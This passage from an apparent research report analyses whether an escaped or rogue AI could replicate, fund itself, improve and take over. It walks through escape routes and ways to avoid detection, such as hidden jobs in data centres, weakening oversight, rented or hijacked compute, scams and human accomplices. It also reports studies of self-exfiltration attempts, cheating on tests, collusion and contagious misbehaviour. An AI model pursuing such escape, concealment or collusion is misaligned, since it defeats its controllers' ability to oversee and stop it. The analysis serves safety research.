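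The hardware requirements fell further in October 2026. Nolan describes how Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it slowly. In a second experiment, Anthropic put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Using GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller open-weight models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic expected a small model to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

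Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Anthropic's software had launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines didn't require a password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps missing.

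This is a strong objection to the claim that such a worm could already spread on real devices, but a weaker one to the TV-box result, which concerns only whether cheap hardware can run the model. Nobody has yet shown a small model that, in one run, breaks into well-defended devices, assembles enough of them to run on, and continues to spread.

### Stealing a guarded model

The models copied in these experiments were all open-weight. No published experiment shows an AI taking a leading model's weights from the company that guards them. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly self-replicate because it needs too much hardware. Hintze expects people would easily detect a current large model spreading in secret, though better hardware and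 algorithms may change this.

Even if an AI could steal the weights of a leading model without fail, it would still need hardware to run them. A thousand hacked office computers could not run a model with five trillion parameters at a useful speed. The AI would need access to a data centre, where the owner keeps track of the chips and can turn them off.

There is some evidence that models would try to copy themselves beyond their controller's reach in some circumstances. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model then had an apparent chance to copy out its weights, it tried to in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. But the researchers had created the motive and the opportunity, and AISI reports no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

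Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication less weight in their safety policies even as models have become better at it. Anthropic once used replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

An AI that couldn't steal its weights might instead try to train a new model to imitate it. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models. Training a single new model took billions of words or word fragments and days of computing, and it still acquired only part of the original's knowledge. Hintze concluded that this method is technically and economically infeasible for large models, at least for now.

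An agent could also copy everything except the model. *OpenClaw* and similar agents store their instructions and memories in a few text files and can send their requests to any of several models. *Personality self-replicators* points out that such an agent needs to copy only those files, which takes seconds. The copy would keep the agent's aims and habits, but it would depend on whoever runs the model. If the original controller runs it, the controller can still cut the copy off, so this doesn't count as an escape. It would count as one if the agent switched to an open-weight model on a machine the controller can't reach, though the agent might then be less capable.

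### When the weights are already outside

Nobody has to steal or smuggle out the weights of an open-weight model, because they are already public. To spread by itself, such a model needs only an instruction to do so and enough hardware.

The instruction could come from a criminal who wants a better worm, or from someone who gives an agent a broad goal and too much freedom. Safety training offers little protection against the criminal, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The hardware is also affordable. Air and colleagues estimate that a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs one or two dollars an hour to rent.

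An AI escapes once copies of it run where the person who launched it can't stop them, even if the developer's security never failed. Anthropic said that a small model spreading this way "would be challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

The AIs that can escape most easily are usually not the strongest, which matters for the one-in-a-thousand claim. Under favourable conditions, a small open-weight model could escape from a careless owner today, but it would start far behind the leading companies' AIs. A leading model would be much more dangerous if it escaped, but it has to get past every barrier. This gap may be short-lived, though. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip, matched GPT-5.4's 33% in the Palisade tests.

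### Staying inside the data centre

An AI might do better to stay on its controller's chips and run its own work there without permission, while continuing its assigned tasks. This would avoid most of the barriers to escape, because the weights are already loaded, the hardware is suitable, and nothing has to cross the company's outer defences. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an AI that diverted 0.1% of them would have 100, more than enough to hold the 5-trillion-parameter model in the table above. Few outside targets could provide as many. The AI would also be close to research code, training data and perhaps unreleased models, which would help it improve itself.

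Unauthorised copying could be hard to spot, because an AI company routinely starts thousands of jobs, copies large models and runs them on many chips. An unauthorised copy with a plausible name might look like one more experiment. If the AI runs the company's computer systems, it might also be able to weaken the oversight that would otherwise expose it.

The known cases are much more modest. Researchers linked with the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. The agent used computing power without authorisation, but on a small scale and with no known attempt to run a copy of itself. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident got administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, the kind of access that hidden work would require. In Liu and colleagues'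 experiment, some agents used access they already had to set up new services under new names. But the agents that launched far too many copies would have been easy to catch in a company where other teams were waiting for the same chips.

A major disadvantage of staying on the controller's hardware is that the controller can still shut the AI down. Chips are expensive, so companies record who uses them and investigate when they go missing. A company that finds a single unauthorised job can stop it, search for others and restrict every copy of the model. It could shut down an AI that exists only in one data centre in an afternoon, whereas an escaped AI may keep running on other machines after losing one.

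It could reduce that risk by preparing its escape while still inside. With access to a company's training hardware, for example, it might train a smaller version of itself that is easier to move and run elsewhere. The controller would bear the training cost that makes this impractical for an outsider. But the smaller version would probably be less capable, and the AI would have to trust it to pursue the same goals.

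## What an escaped AI could acquire and how fast it could improve

The first escaped copy of an AI runs on a machine that somebody else owns or that costs money to rent. If the owner switches off the machine or the money runs out, the copy is lost. Step 4 of the chain, in which the AI survives and grows, therefore depends on whether copies can replace themselves faster than people remove them. Whether the AI can also improve depends on how much compute those copies collect.

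In November 2024, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat, according to Air and colleagues. Pan and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar threat models, and name acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement as the three key abilities. Most experiments since then have tested self-replication. Much less is known about acquiring resources, because nobody has yet observed an escaped AI trying to support itself.

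### How many replacements each copy makes

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will grow by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. For an escaped AI, the equivalent is the average number of working copies that each copy sets up before it loses its hardware. This report calls that number *R*, which is unrelated to *r*, the returns to research. The population of copies grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

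Suppose each copy lasts 30 days on average and acquires enough hardware for a new copy every 25 days. Each copy then produces an average of 30/25, or 1.2, new copies in its lifetime (*R* = 1.2). The population doubles about every 104 days, and 100 copies become about 1,140 in a year. If defenders find copies twice as fast, each lasts 15 days on average and *R* falls to 0.6. The population then halves every 26 days, and starting from 100 copies, the chance that any remain after a year is below 1%.

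Luck matters most at the start, when there are few copies. If replacements and shutdowns happen at random at these steady rates, a population that grows on average and starts with *n* copies still has a (1/R)^n probability of dying out. With *R* at 1.2, that probability is 83% for a single copy and 16% for ten.

Copying speed hardly limits *R*. At an hour per copy, the slowest pace in the Palisade tests, one copy could set up 240 others in the ten days that a company typically takes to detect an intrusion. The main limit is the number of machines with suitable chips and weak security. That number shrinks as copies take over machines and owners repair them. If *R* starts at 3, growth stops when only a third of the vulnerable machines are left, because each copy then finds a third as many targets and *R* falls to 1.

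Defenders can't rely on a fixed pattern to detect the copying. Air and colleagues found that their agents used several methods to transfer the weights and set up each copy differently. Some agents realised that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead.

### Crowds, leaks and variants

*R* may also depend on how many copies there are. In the simplest model by Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, each copy's attempt to add others succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds κ copies on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members in the same period. *R* is then:

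κq / μ

If the copies work alone, *R* is the same for a thousand copies as for ten. But if they share discoveries, a larger group succeeds more often, so a small group can die out while a large group of the same AI grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but would have to succeed 20% of the time to make up for their losses, so *R* is 0.5. Each doubling of the group cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4%, and *R* reaches 1 at about 463 agents. This threshold is very sensitive to the example's assumptions. It would rise to about 21,000 if defenders removed agents 50% faster, and fall to about 90 if the original 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time.

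These numbers are illustrative, and Crawley and Tanaka don't know whether any existing population is near a threshold. Their model also favours the AI by assuming that hardware never runs short and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. But if such thresholds exist, tests on small groups could be misleading. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for its fluid-flow proof, but its published results for groups of agents on hacking-related tasks stop at 16 agents. An AI that escaped as a single copy would probably start below any threshold, but a group like the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face might not.

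*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that rogue copies can also persist with *R* below 1 if new ones keep escaping. If ten new copies escape in each generation and *R* is 0.8, the population levels off at 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. If the number of escapes per generation keeps growing, the population does too, even though the descendants of each escaped copy eventually die out. With many controllers, careless users of open-weight models could keep letting new copies escape.

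If copies differ, defenders could appear to be succeeding while a harder-to-find variant spreads. Suppose 99 of 100 copies have an *R* of 0.8, but one has changed its instructions in a way that makes it harder to find, giving it an *R* of 1.1. After 20 generations, the expected population is only about eight, but about seven of those descend from the harder-to-find copy, and their number is growing. Cadotte compares this to drugs that kill most of an infection and leave the resistant germs behind. It is uncertain when, or whether, AIs will start to evolve like this outside a laboratory.

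### Rent, income and identity checks

Copies on rented machines have to earn the rent. For Qwen3.6-27B that is only $1–2 an hour, but Air and colleagues give a price of $5–8 for the two faster chips that run Qwen3.5-122B. The last row of this table applies the price of the faster chips to a model with 5 trillion parameters:

| Parameters | Chips | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
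| 27 billion | 1 | $1–2 | $730–1,460 |
| 122 billion | 2 | $5–8 | $3,650–5,840 |
| 5 trillion | 63 | $160–250 | $115,000–184,000 |

An escaped AI could work as a freelance programmer. A competent one earns enough to pay for the smallest model, and one machine can run several agents at once. The AI could also run scams, demand ransoms or steal cryptocurrency, which it can hold without a bank account. There is little evidence of how well current models would do at any of this, beyond Mythos 5's failed attempt to find money for a phone number. Income might fall as the number of copies grows, because they would compete for the same work and people would learn to recognise the scams.

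Spending the money may be harder than getting it. Large cloud companies require a payment card and identity checks, which models could not reliably pass as of February 2026. Providers can also close accounts that scan the internet for targets or pay with stolen cards. But some smaller firms rent machines with eight high-end chips and ask very little about the customer. An AI that did nothing conspicuous on one of those machines would look like any other customer running a model.

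These limits become stricter as the AI grows. So many chips are scattered around the world that an AI looking for ten could probably find them. An AI that wanted ten thousand would have to deal with the few companies that own that many, and those companies have good reason to ask who is renting them. *R* could therefore be well above 1 for a small population and drop below 1 long before the AI's compute approached a leading developer's.

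### Accomplices, stolen computing and friendly governments

An escaped AI without identity documents could pay people who have them to open accounts, take delivery of chips or set up a company that looks like an ordinary start-up, perhaps without their knowing who was paying them. The AI could also pretend to be a person. Techdirt describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board. They created an account whose name looked the same as the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of an identical-looking Latin one.

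Accomplices are also a risk to the AI because, by the at-least-one formula, each one it adds raises the chance that it is exposed. If it has 50 accomplices and each has a 1% chance per month of exposing it, it has a 61% chance of going a month without exposure but only a 0.2% chance of going a year. It could limit the damage by running many separate operations, so that one exposure closes only one of them. Police find criminal networks organised this way hard to eliminate.

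Stolen computing time requires neither payment nor identification. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec used a honeypot, a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service, to capture the instructions for an attack agent. The agent looks for AI models that their owners have left open to the internet and uses them to plan up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). It steals login credentials, installs software that mines cryptocurrency, and reinfects machines after their owners clean them. The owners of the hijacked models pay for the computing, while the attackers stay anonymous and avoid account bans. Humans ran this agent, but a rogue AI could use the same method.

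An escaped AI would have many machines to steal from. The security company Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers, in more than 130 countries, that run Ollama, a program for using open-weight models. In June 2026, Sysdig saw an attacker use exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool. One piece of cryptocurrency-mining malware infected more than 3,400 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*.

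But few of those machines are likely to have the chips that a leading model needs, and an agent that uses a stranger's model without permission loses access when the stranger notices. Using someone else's model can also reveal the agent. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attackers in Symantec's case sent their full instructions to the decoy. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, so a rogue AI would also have to compete with many others for exposed models.

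A government could remove most of these obstacles by giving the AI a data centre, which it might do if it wanted the AI's skills and believed it could direct them. If the government can direct the AI, it has become a controller and the AI is no longer rogue. Otherwise, the AI has chips, money and police protection, and other countries can't get it removed by reporting it to a cloud company. But the AI would first have to persuade a government to trust a system that had already escaped from one controller.

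### Research on 1% of the compute

Suppose an escaped AI overcomes these obstacles and acquires 1% of a leading developer's compute. If the developer has a million high-end chips, the AI would have 10,000, which would cost $220–350 million a year to rent at the prices above, so 1% is a generous assumption.

With less compute, the AI gets through less research per year, and each doubling of its software takes longer. If research speed is proportional to compute, an AI with 1% of the compute takes 100 times as long per doubling. The penalty is smaller if extra chips bring diminishing returns, for instance because a large developer tries the best ideas first and spends the rest of its chips on worse ones. If research speed goes with the square root of compute, the AI takes only ten times as long. For a developer whose software doubles in effectiveness every six months, the comparison looks like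 this:

| Share of the developer's compute | Time per doubling, if speed is proportional to compute | Time per doubling, if speed goes with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10% | 5 years | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 50 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 500 years | 16 years |

If returns to research (*r*) are above 1, the escaped AI's doublings would get shorter, but so would the developer's, and the escaped AI would still fall behind. If *r* is 1.2, the developer completes ten doublings in about three years. The escaped AI, with 1% of the compute, needs about 31 years if speed is proportional to the square root of compute, and over 300 if speed is proportional to compute.

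An escaped AI would also struggle to train a full-size model, because it would need as much computation as the developer does. If a training run took the developer three months using all its chips, an escaped AI with 1% as many chips would need 25 years. It would need even longer if its chips were in many different places and had to communicate over the internet. It would therefore have to train smaller models or improve the weights it already had.

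### How a small AI might keep up

The table assumes that the escaped AI makes every advance itself, but it could also read published research, download new open-weight models and try to steal companies' secrets. If it stayed six months behind a developer whose software doubled in effectiveness every six months, its software would always be half as effective, however little research it did. That is much better than falling decades behind, but the AI can't take the lead by copying. Switching to a new open-weight model would also mean replacing its own weights with ones somebody else had trained, and the new model might not share its goals.

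The AI could catch up by finding a far more efficient method. If research speed is proportional to compute, an AI with 1% of the developer's chips would need a hundredfold improvement to match the developer. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026, and at that rate a hundredfold improvement would take the whole industry about five years. The developer's AIs would be searching for the same method with 100 times the compute. If the chance of finding it first is proportional to compute, the developer has a 99% chance. If it is proportional to the square root of compute, the developer has a 91% chance.

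The remaining possibility is that the AI works in secret for years. Under the square-root assumption, an AI that nobody was looking for could achieve a doubling in five years and then continue. But if it had a 20% chance of being discovered each year, it would have a 33% chance of lasting five years and about a one-in-70,000 chance of lasting fifty. It could reduce the risk by staying small, but then it would have less compute and need even more time. A hidden AI would gain most if the controllers agreed to pause their research, because they would then stop pulling ahead of it. A long pause would therefore be safer if controllers also searched for escaped copies.

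### Improving before escaping

An AI that wants to become more capable has a strong reason not to leave a leading developer early. While it stays, it can benefit from doublings every six months, whereas each doubling would take at least five years outside with 1% of the compute, unless it could copy other people's advances.

But the advantage comes from the company's authorised research. Secret work on the company's chips would be far slower. An AI that diverted 0.1% of them would need at least 16 years per doubling (last row of the table). To improve at full speed, it would have to do its assigned research well and somehow ensure that the resulting models shared its goals, while people tested those models and reviewed its work.

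That exposes the AI to discovery for as long as it stays, and current models are not especially discreet. *Landmark new METR report*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that an AI might start an unauthorised deployment inside an AI company because developers train models to solve problems aggressively by any available means, and more compute often helps. METR found that agents regularly tried to cheat on its hardest tests, often flagrantly. Staff would probably notice an AI that took chips just as flagrantly.

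These calculations make it look unlikely that an AI could escape onto the internet and grow there in secret until it could defeat everyone, which is a common picture of AI takeover. If the developer it left keeps doubling the effectiveness of its software every six months, that software will be about 1,000 times as effective after five years, while the escaped AI's own research will at best have doubled the effectiveness of its software. An escaped AI is therefore likely to be most dangerous soon after it leaves, especially if it was already far ahead of other AIs. An AI might still leave early if it expected its controller to shut it down or retrain it, or it might stay and send out a copy as a backup.

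The one-in-a-thousand claim therefore depends heavily on which controller fails. An AI that escapes from a small company has little compute before it leaves and probably little afterwards. Its fastest way to get more may be to break into a larger controller's data centre.

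## How one controller's failure could spread to others

More than one AI could go rogue, although the claim is usually stated as one rogue AI against 999 loyal ones. A rogue AI that broke into a larger controller's data centre might gain control of the AI running there as well as the chips. Other AIs might also turn out to be disloyal without any attack, because they share the first one's flaw or because flawed AIs helped to build them. Experiments support parts of each of these routes, but no controller's loss of control is known to have caused another's.

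### From one AI to the next

The 2026 incidents show that AIs can break into other organisations' systems. No AI in those incidents took over another controller's AI, which would mean reaching the machines that the other AI runs on and replacing its weights or changing its instructions.

One controller's failure might spread to another through text alone. Agents read messages, shared files and the output of tools, and what they read affects what they do next. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an epidemic. One agent misbehaves by accident, other agents read its work and continue it, and the behaviour spreads if they pass it on faster than anyone corrects it. This can happen without any change to the agents' weights. If each affected agent hands its work to *d* others before somebody corrects it, and each recipient goes along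 with probability *q*, then each affected agent spreads the behaviour to an average of *d* × *q* others, which is the reproduction number.

The researchers built 20 scenarios to measure how readily agents go along with misconduct, including a software release, a medical communication and the shutdown of a model. In each one, the agent could finish the job safely or do something prohibited. A version of the Qwen model with weakened refusals wrote the start of each task, stopping just before it took the prohibited action. The researchers then gave this text to four other model set-ups as if it were their own history, with the instruction "Continue".

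On ordinary versions of the tasks, these set-ups took the prohibited action in at most one of 20 scenarios. After the bad start, they took it in 8 to 19 of them. They took it 5 to 45 percentage points more often after the bad start than when the researchers simply asked for the harmful action.

If agents outside the laboratory went along with bad behaviour 40% of the time, it would spread once each affected agent reached more than 2.5 others, and at 95%, slightly more than one. But the agents in the experiment believed the bad start was their own earlier work, and a message from another company's AI would probably carry less authority. Wu and colleagues also didn't test whether an affected agent would pass the behaviour on.

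The researchers did find routes a failure could take. In one common way of testing coding agents, two supposedly separate environments shared a network by default, and text passed between them until the researchers switched the network off. That route was within a single controller, but a public website could also carry text between controllers. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on the German-language wiki mentioned earlier, where any other company's agents could have read them.

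Agents' behaviour can also drift without one agent passing a plan to another. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that AI agents became more antisocial as they played repeated three-player games that rewarded selfish moves. Repeating the agents' original instructions often made this worse.

### The same flaw in many places

AIs that share a flaw can fail in the same way without a rogue AI contacting them. For example, if a thousand controllers run the same model, and that model tends to explain away signs that it is doing harm, every controller has that problem, whatever instructions they give the model.

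The best evidence on shared flaws comes from ordinary software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of one program, and many versions failed in the same ways. In a larger study of twelve models and 224 problems, combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. If similar models write, defend and test a company's software, they may all miss the same security flaw.

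A rogue AI might be unusually good at finding such holes, because it could test attacks on copies of itself and expect many of them to work on related models. Models also tend to judge similar models too favourably, so a defending AI might trust a rogue one from its own family more than it should. Nobody has tested either possibility with a real rogue AI. Models that make the same programming errors also won't necessarily all become disloyal. In the 2026 security tests, models that faced the same badly configured environment behaved quite differently from one another.

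### Flawed AIs that help to build their successors

Controllers increasingly use AI to write training data, run experiments and check new models, so a flaw in a current model could be passed on to later ones. In one example, called subliminal learning, researchers tell a model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too, although the numbers never mention them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the weights. If that is right, the effect may not matter much in full-scale training.

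In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of what might happen if such flaws passed from one generation to the next. David Johnston, its main author, divided the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation, and uncooperative labour makes it harder to oversee. Labour is divided by task, so an AI that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool. Human developers also contribute, but their number stays fixed while AI labour grows.

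| Quantity | Symbol | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share of AI labour | q_u | 5% at the start |
| Cooperative share of AI labour | q_c | 95% at the start |
| Human labour, as a multiple of AI labour | q_h | 5 at the start |
| Leakage: the fraction of human or cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI | k | 6.2% |
| Self-propagation: how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, compared with cooperative labour | k_uu | 1 |
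| Coverage: the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found | O_obs | 50% at the start |
| Fixed fraction: the fraction they have found and fixed | O_fix | 28% at the start |

New uncooperative labour comes from leakage and self-propagation. Call the total before any fixes *G*:

G = k·q_c + k·q_h + k_uu·q_u

Fixes stop some of it, which leaves:

F_u = (1 − O_fix) × G

All new AI labour, of both kinds, is:

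F = q_c + q_h + k_uu·q_u − 0.7 × O_fix × G

The last term is there because some fixes, such as filters, throw work away instead of correcting it. The uncooperative share of the whole pool then moves towards its share of the new labour:

q_u′ = 1.75 × (F_u/F − q_u)

Here q_u′ is the change in *q_u* while AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, and 1.75 reflects how quickly new AI models replace old ones. The model measures progress by the growth of AI labour rather than by calendar time, so a fast and a slow takeoff follow the same path.

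Coverage depends on three stocks: problems that developers have found but not fixed (*b*), problems they have fixed (*s*), and ways of misbehaving that monitoring misses, which EleutherAI calls evasion (*e*):

O_obs = (b + s) / (b + s + e)

O_fix = s / (b + s + e)

With two constants rounded to 1, the stocks change like this:

b′ = (q_c + q_h)/F − 1.27b − b

s′ = 1.27b − s

e′ = 1 + 2·q_u/F − e

People and cooperative AI find problems, and developers fix them at a rate of 1.27. Evasion grows partly because AI becomes more complicated (the 1 in its equation) and partly because uncooperative labour works to hide (the term with *q_u*). The model assumes that this labour is twice as good at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring, counting both skill and effort. The last term in each equation accounts for growth in total AI labour, since every stock is measured relative to it.

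### One run of the model

At the start, leakage produces 0.062 × (0.95 + 5), or 0.369 units of uncooperative labour, and self-propagation adds 0.05. Fixes stop 28% of this total, which leaves 0.302. New AI labour totals 5.92 units, so 5.1% of it is uncooperative. This is just above the existing 5%, so the uncooperative share hardly changes.

The balance changes as AI takes over more of the work:

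| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | Uncooperative share | Part of *G* due to self-propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (start) | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 6% | 33% |
| 3 | 8% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 62% |
| Long run | about 25% | 84% |

EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk, but admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If AI labour doubles every five months, it matches human labour after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years later. The share then rises very slowly, passing 20% more than five years after AI labour matches human labour. By the time it levels off, coverage has fallen from 50% to about 34%, and the fixed fraction from 28% to 19%.

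The model's starting assumption that AI speeds up its own development by 20% may already be out of date. METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was closer to a doubling, the point at which AI labour matches human labour in the model.

Such a small leak can grow so much because uncooperative labour can produce successors. Roughly, a leak of 6.2% adds about 4.5% of uncooperative labour per generation after fixes. If that labour left no successors, the uncooperative share would stay around 5%. But if it reproduces as well as cooperative labour and fixes stop 28% of each generation, the other 72% carries over, and the leak accumulates to about 4.5/0.28, or 16%. Evasion then lowers the fraction that fixes stop, which raises the total to about 25%. If uncooperative labour reproduces just 3–4% better than cooperative labour, fixes can no longer stabilise its share, and it takes over the whole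 pool.

Small changes in the other direction make the outcome much safer. The uncooperative share stays below 10% if leakage from AI labour is half the estimate, if uncooperative labour reproduces about 30% less well, if developers spend three times as much on monitoring, or if they fix known problems six times as fast. Faster fixing alone can't push the share below about 8%, because developers can fix only problems they have found. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random from plausible ranges, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs.

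The misbehaviour developers observe would give them some warning. If it is no higher than today's when AI labour matches human labour, the chance of staying below 10% rises to 60%, but if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. A clean record does not prove safety, because every good path in the sample had a bad one that looked almost identical.

### How much weight the model can bear

The 25% figure is not a forecast, because the model treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating and almost none of it is today. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language version of the research, says that uncooperative models still can't sustain themselves without human help. If a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%.

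Most of the other values are rough too. Developers' tests and monitoring found misbehaviour about 2.5% of the time, and the 5% starting share doubles that figure on a guess that they miss half of it. The value of 1 for self-propagation is a default. Nobody can measure it to within 3–4%, so the model can't be used to distinguish a stable 25% from a complete takeover.

In the model, "takeover" also means only that uncooperative AIs do nearly all the work of building AI. The equations are least reliable when uncooperative AIs do a large share of that work, because they might then sabotage the other AIs, or alarmed developers might move their spending to safety.

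The model's most important limitation for the one-in-a-thousand claim is that it covers a single workforce with no rival controllers, so it can't show how a failure at one company would reach another. It does show that a small, constant leak can stay small or take over the workforce, depending on whether failures reproduce. That could happen inside many companies at once without any of them obviously losing control. The other 999 AIs might then be uncooperative in some fraction of their work, which would make them neither loyal nor rogue.

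Their controllers might not know how large that fraction was. EleutherAI found that Anthropic tended to detect more misbehaviour in older Claude models when it re-tested them with newer audits.

### Would uncooperative AIs work together?

A thousand partly uncooperative AIs would be much more dangerous if they worked together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this kind of unwanted cooperation *collusion*. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), two AIs have reason to collude whenever doing so makes it easier for both to reach their goals. Collusion is most likely between copies of one AI, or between an AI and its improved successors, if they have the same goals.

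Current models will sometimes collude when offered the chance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered competing agents a tool for secretly coordinating with another player. Many accepted, often while acknowledging that it was unfair to the other players. Some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, refused when the offer said the tool was unfair but accepted it when the wording was neutral. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also cooperated, on a far larger scale, but they were all copies of a few models from one developer. Neither case shows AIs from different controllers cooperating against people.

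AIs with different goals would also have good reasons to betray each other. If each wants the world arranged its own way, allies will later become enemies, and whichever strikes first may win. An AI that reported a conspiracy would gain people's trust and get rid of a rival. As with human accomplices, each AI that joins a plot raises the chance of exposure, so a large conspiracy would be fragile.

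But extra members add much less risk if the AIs are copies of one model, since the copies would probably all make the same choice. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that collusion gets harder as AIs become more numerous, more diverse, and more adversarial in their roles. Controllers could also make collusion harder by rewarding AIs that report others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests a pool of bounties for this, and points out that even imperfect detection can deter collusion.

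*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* casts doubt on all such schemes. An AI that watches others has to be clever enough to see through their tricks, but an AI that clever might betray its controllers itself.

The argument from betrayal also has a historical reply. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares advanced AIs to colonial powers that hated each other but still divided up other people's land. The powers could bargain with each other quickly and in detail, while the people who lived there had little say. Advanced AIs might likewise make deals more easily with each other than with humans, especially if they could inspect each other's code or build a joint successor that served all their goals.

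The comparison makes an alliance plausible, but an alliance would depend on AIs being able to make promises that still bind them once humans have lost control. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines GPT-6 planting a hidden flaw that lets a later model, GPT-8, escape, in return for a share of the power GPT-8 later wins. Once GPT-8 had that power, it could refuse to share it. Until somebody shows how AIs could enforce such a bargain, cooperation between copies of one model is a much better-supported worry than an alliance between different models.

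### Losing control to many AIs at once

Even AIs that never form an alliance could leave humans powerless. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) compares our possible position to that of chimpanzees. No single person or institution rules the world, and humans often fight each other, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. Many misaligned AIs could likewise compete without any of them winning, and humans would still have lost control. If so, takeover could happen without one AI gaining the decisive strategic advantage that step 5 of the chain assumes.

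One controller's failure could also trigger others without any contact between their AIs. Carlsmith points out that an AI with its own long-term goals may behave well for years because it expects people to catch and correct it if it doesn't. If another AI's attack caused enough chaos, AIs that had seemed loyal might stop expecting this and decide to turn on their controllers too. This is conjecture, and it could happen only if those AIs were already secretly disloyal.

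Carlsmith considers the human position tenuous if nearly all the most capable AIs are seeking power against people's wishes and also drive most of the world's scientific and economic growth. A failure rate of one in a thousand is far below that, as long as the other 999 AIs really are loyal. For many AIs to take over at once, the first failure would have to spread, or most of the others would have to share the same flaw from the start.

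## Whether one AI could outgrow all the others

If the other 999 AIs stay loyal, a rogue AI has to defeat both them and the people who run them, which requires a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom used this term in 2014 for a lead, in technology or otherwise, that would let its holder take over the world, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

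Bostrom argued that the chance of anyone getting such an advantage depends largely on how long takeoff lasts, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts decades, several developers will go through it at the same time, and those behind can copy those in front. If it lasts days or weeks, the first developer to start will probably finish before anyone else begins.

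### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same rate. If the effectiveness of their software doubles every year, the leader's software is about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as effective as the follower's. If it doubles every month, six months is six doublings, and the leader's software is 64 times (2^6) as effective.

If the doublings get faster, a fixed lead in months becomes a larger and larger advantage. Suppose returns to research are 1.2, the leader's first doubling takes a year, and a follower on the same path is six months behind. The leader's software is 1.4 times as effective as the follower's at first, 2.4 times after six years, 8.5 times after eight, and about 4,200 times after nine, when the growth formula is close to breaking down. For most of that time, the follower would have little reason to think it was losing.

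But a decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals combined. As a rough measure of strength, multiply each controller's compute by the effectiveness of its software, then add up the results for the rivals. If a thousand controllers have equal compute, an AI with software 64 times as effective as everyone else's has 64/(64 + 999), or 6%, of the total. To equal the other 999, it has to be 999 times as effective, which takes almost exactly ten doublings. In general, an AI with a share *s* of the world's compute has to be this many doublings ahead:

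log₂((1 − s) / s)

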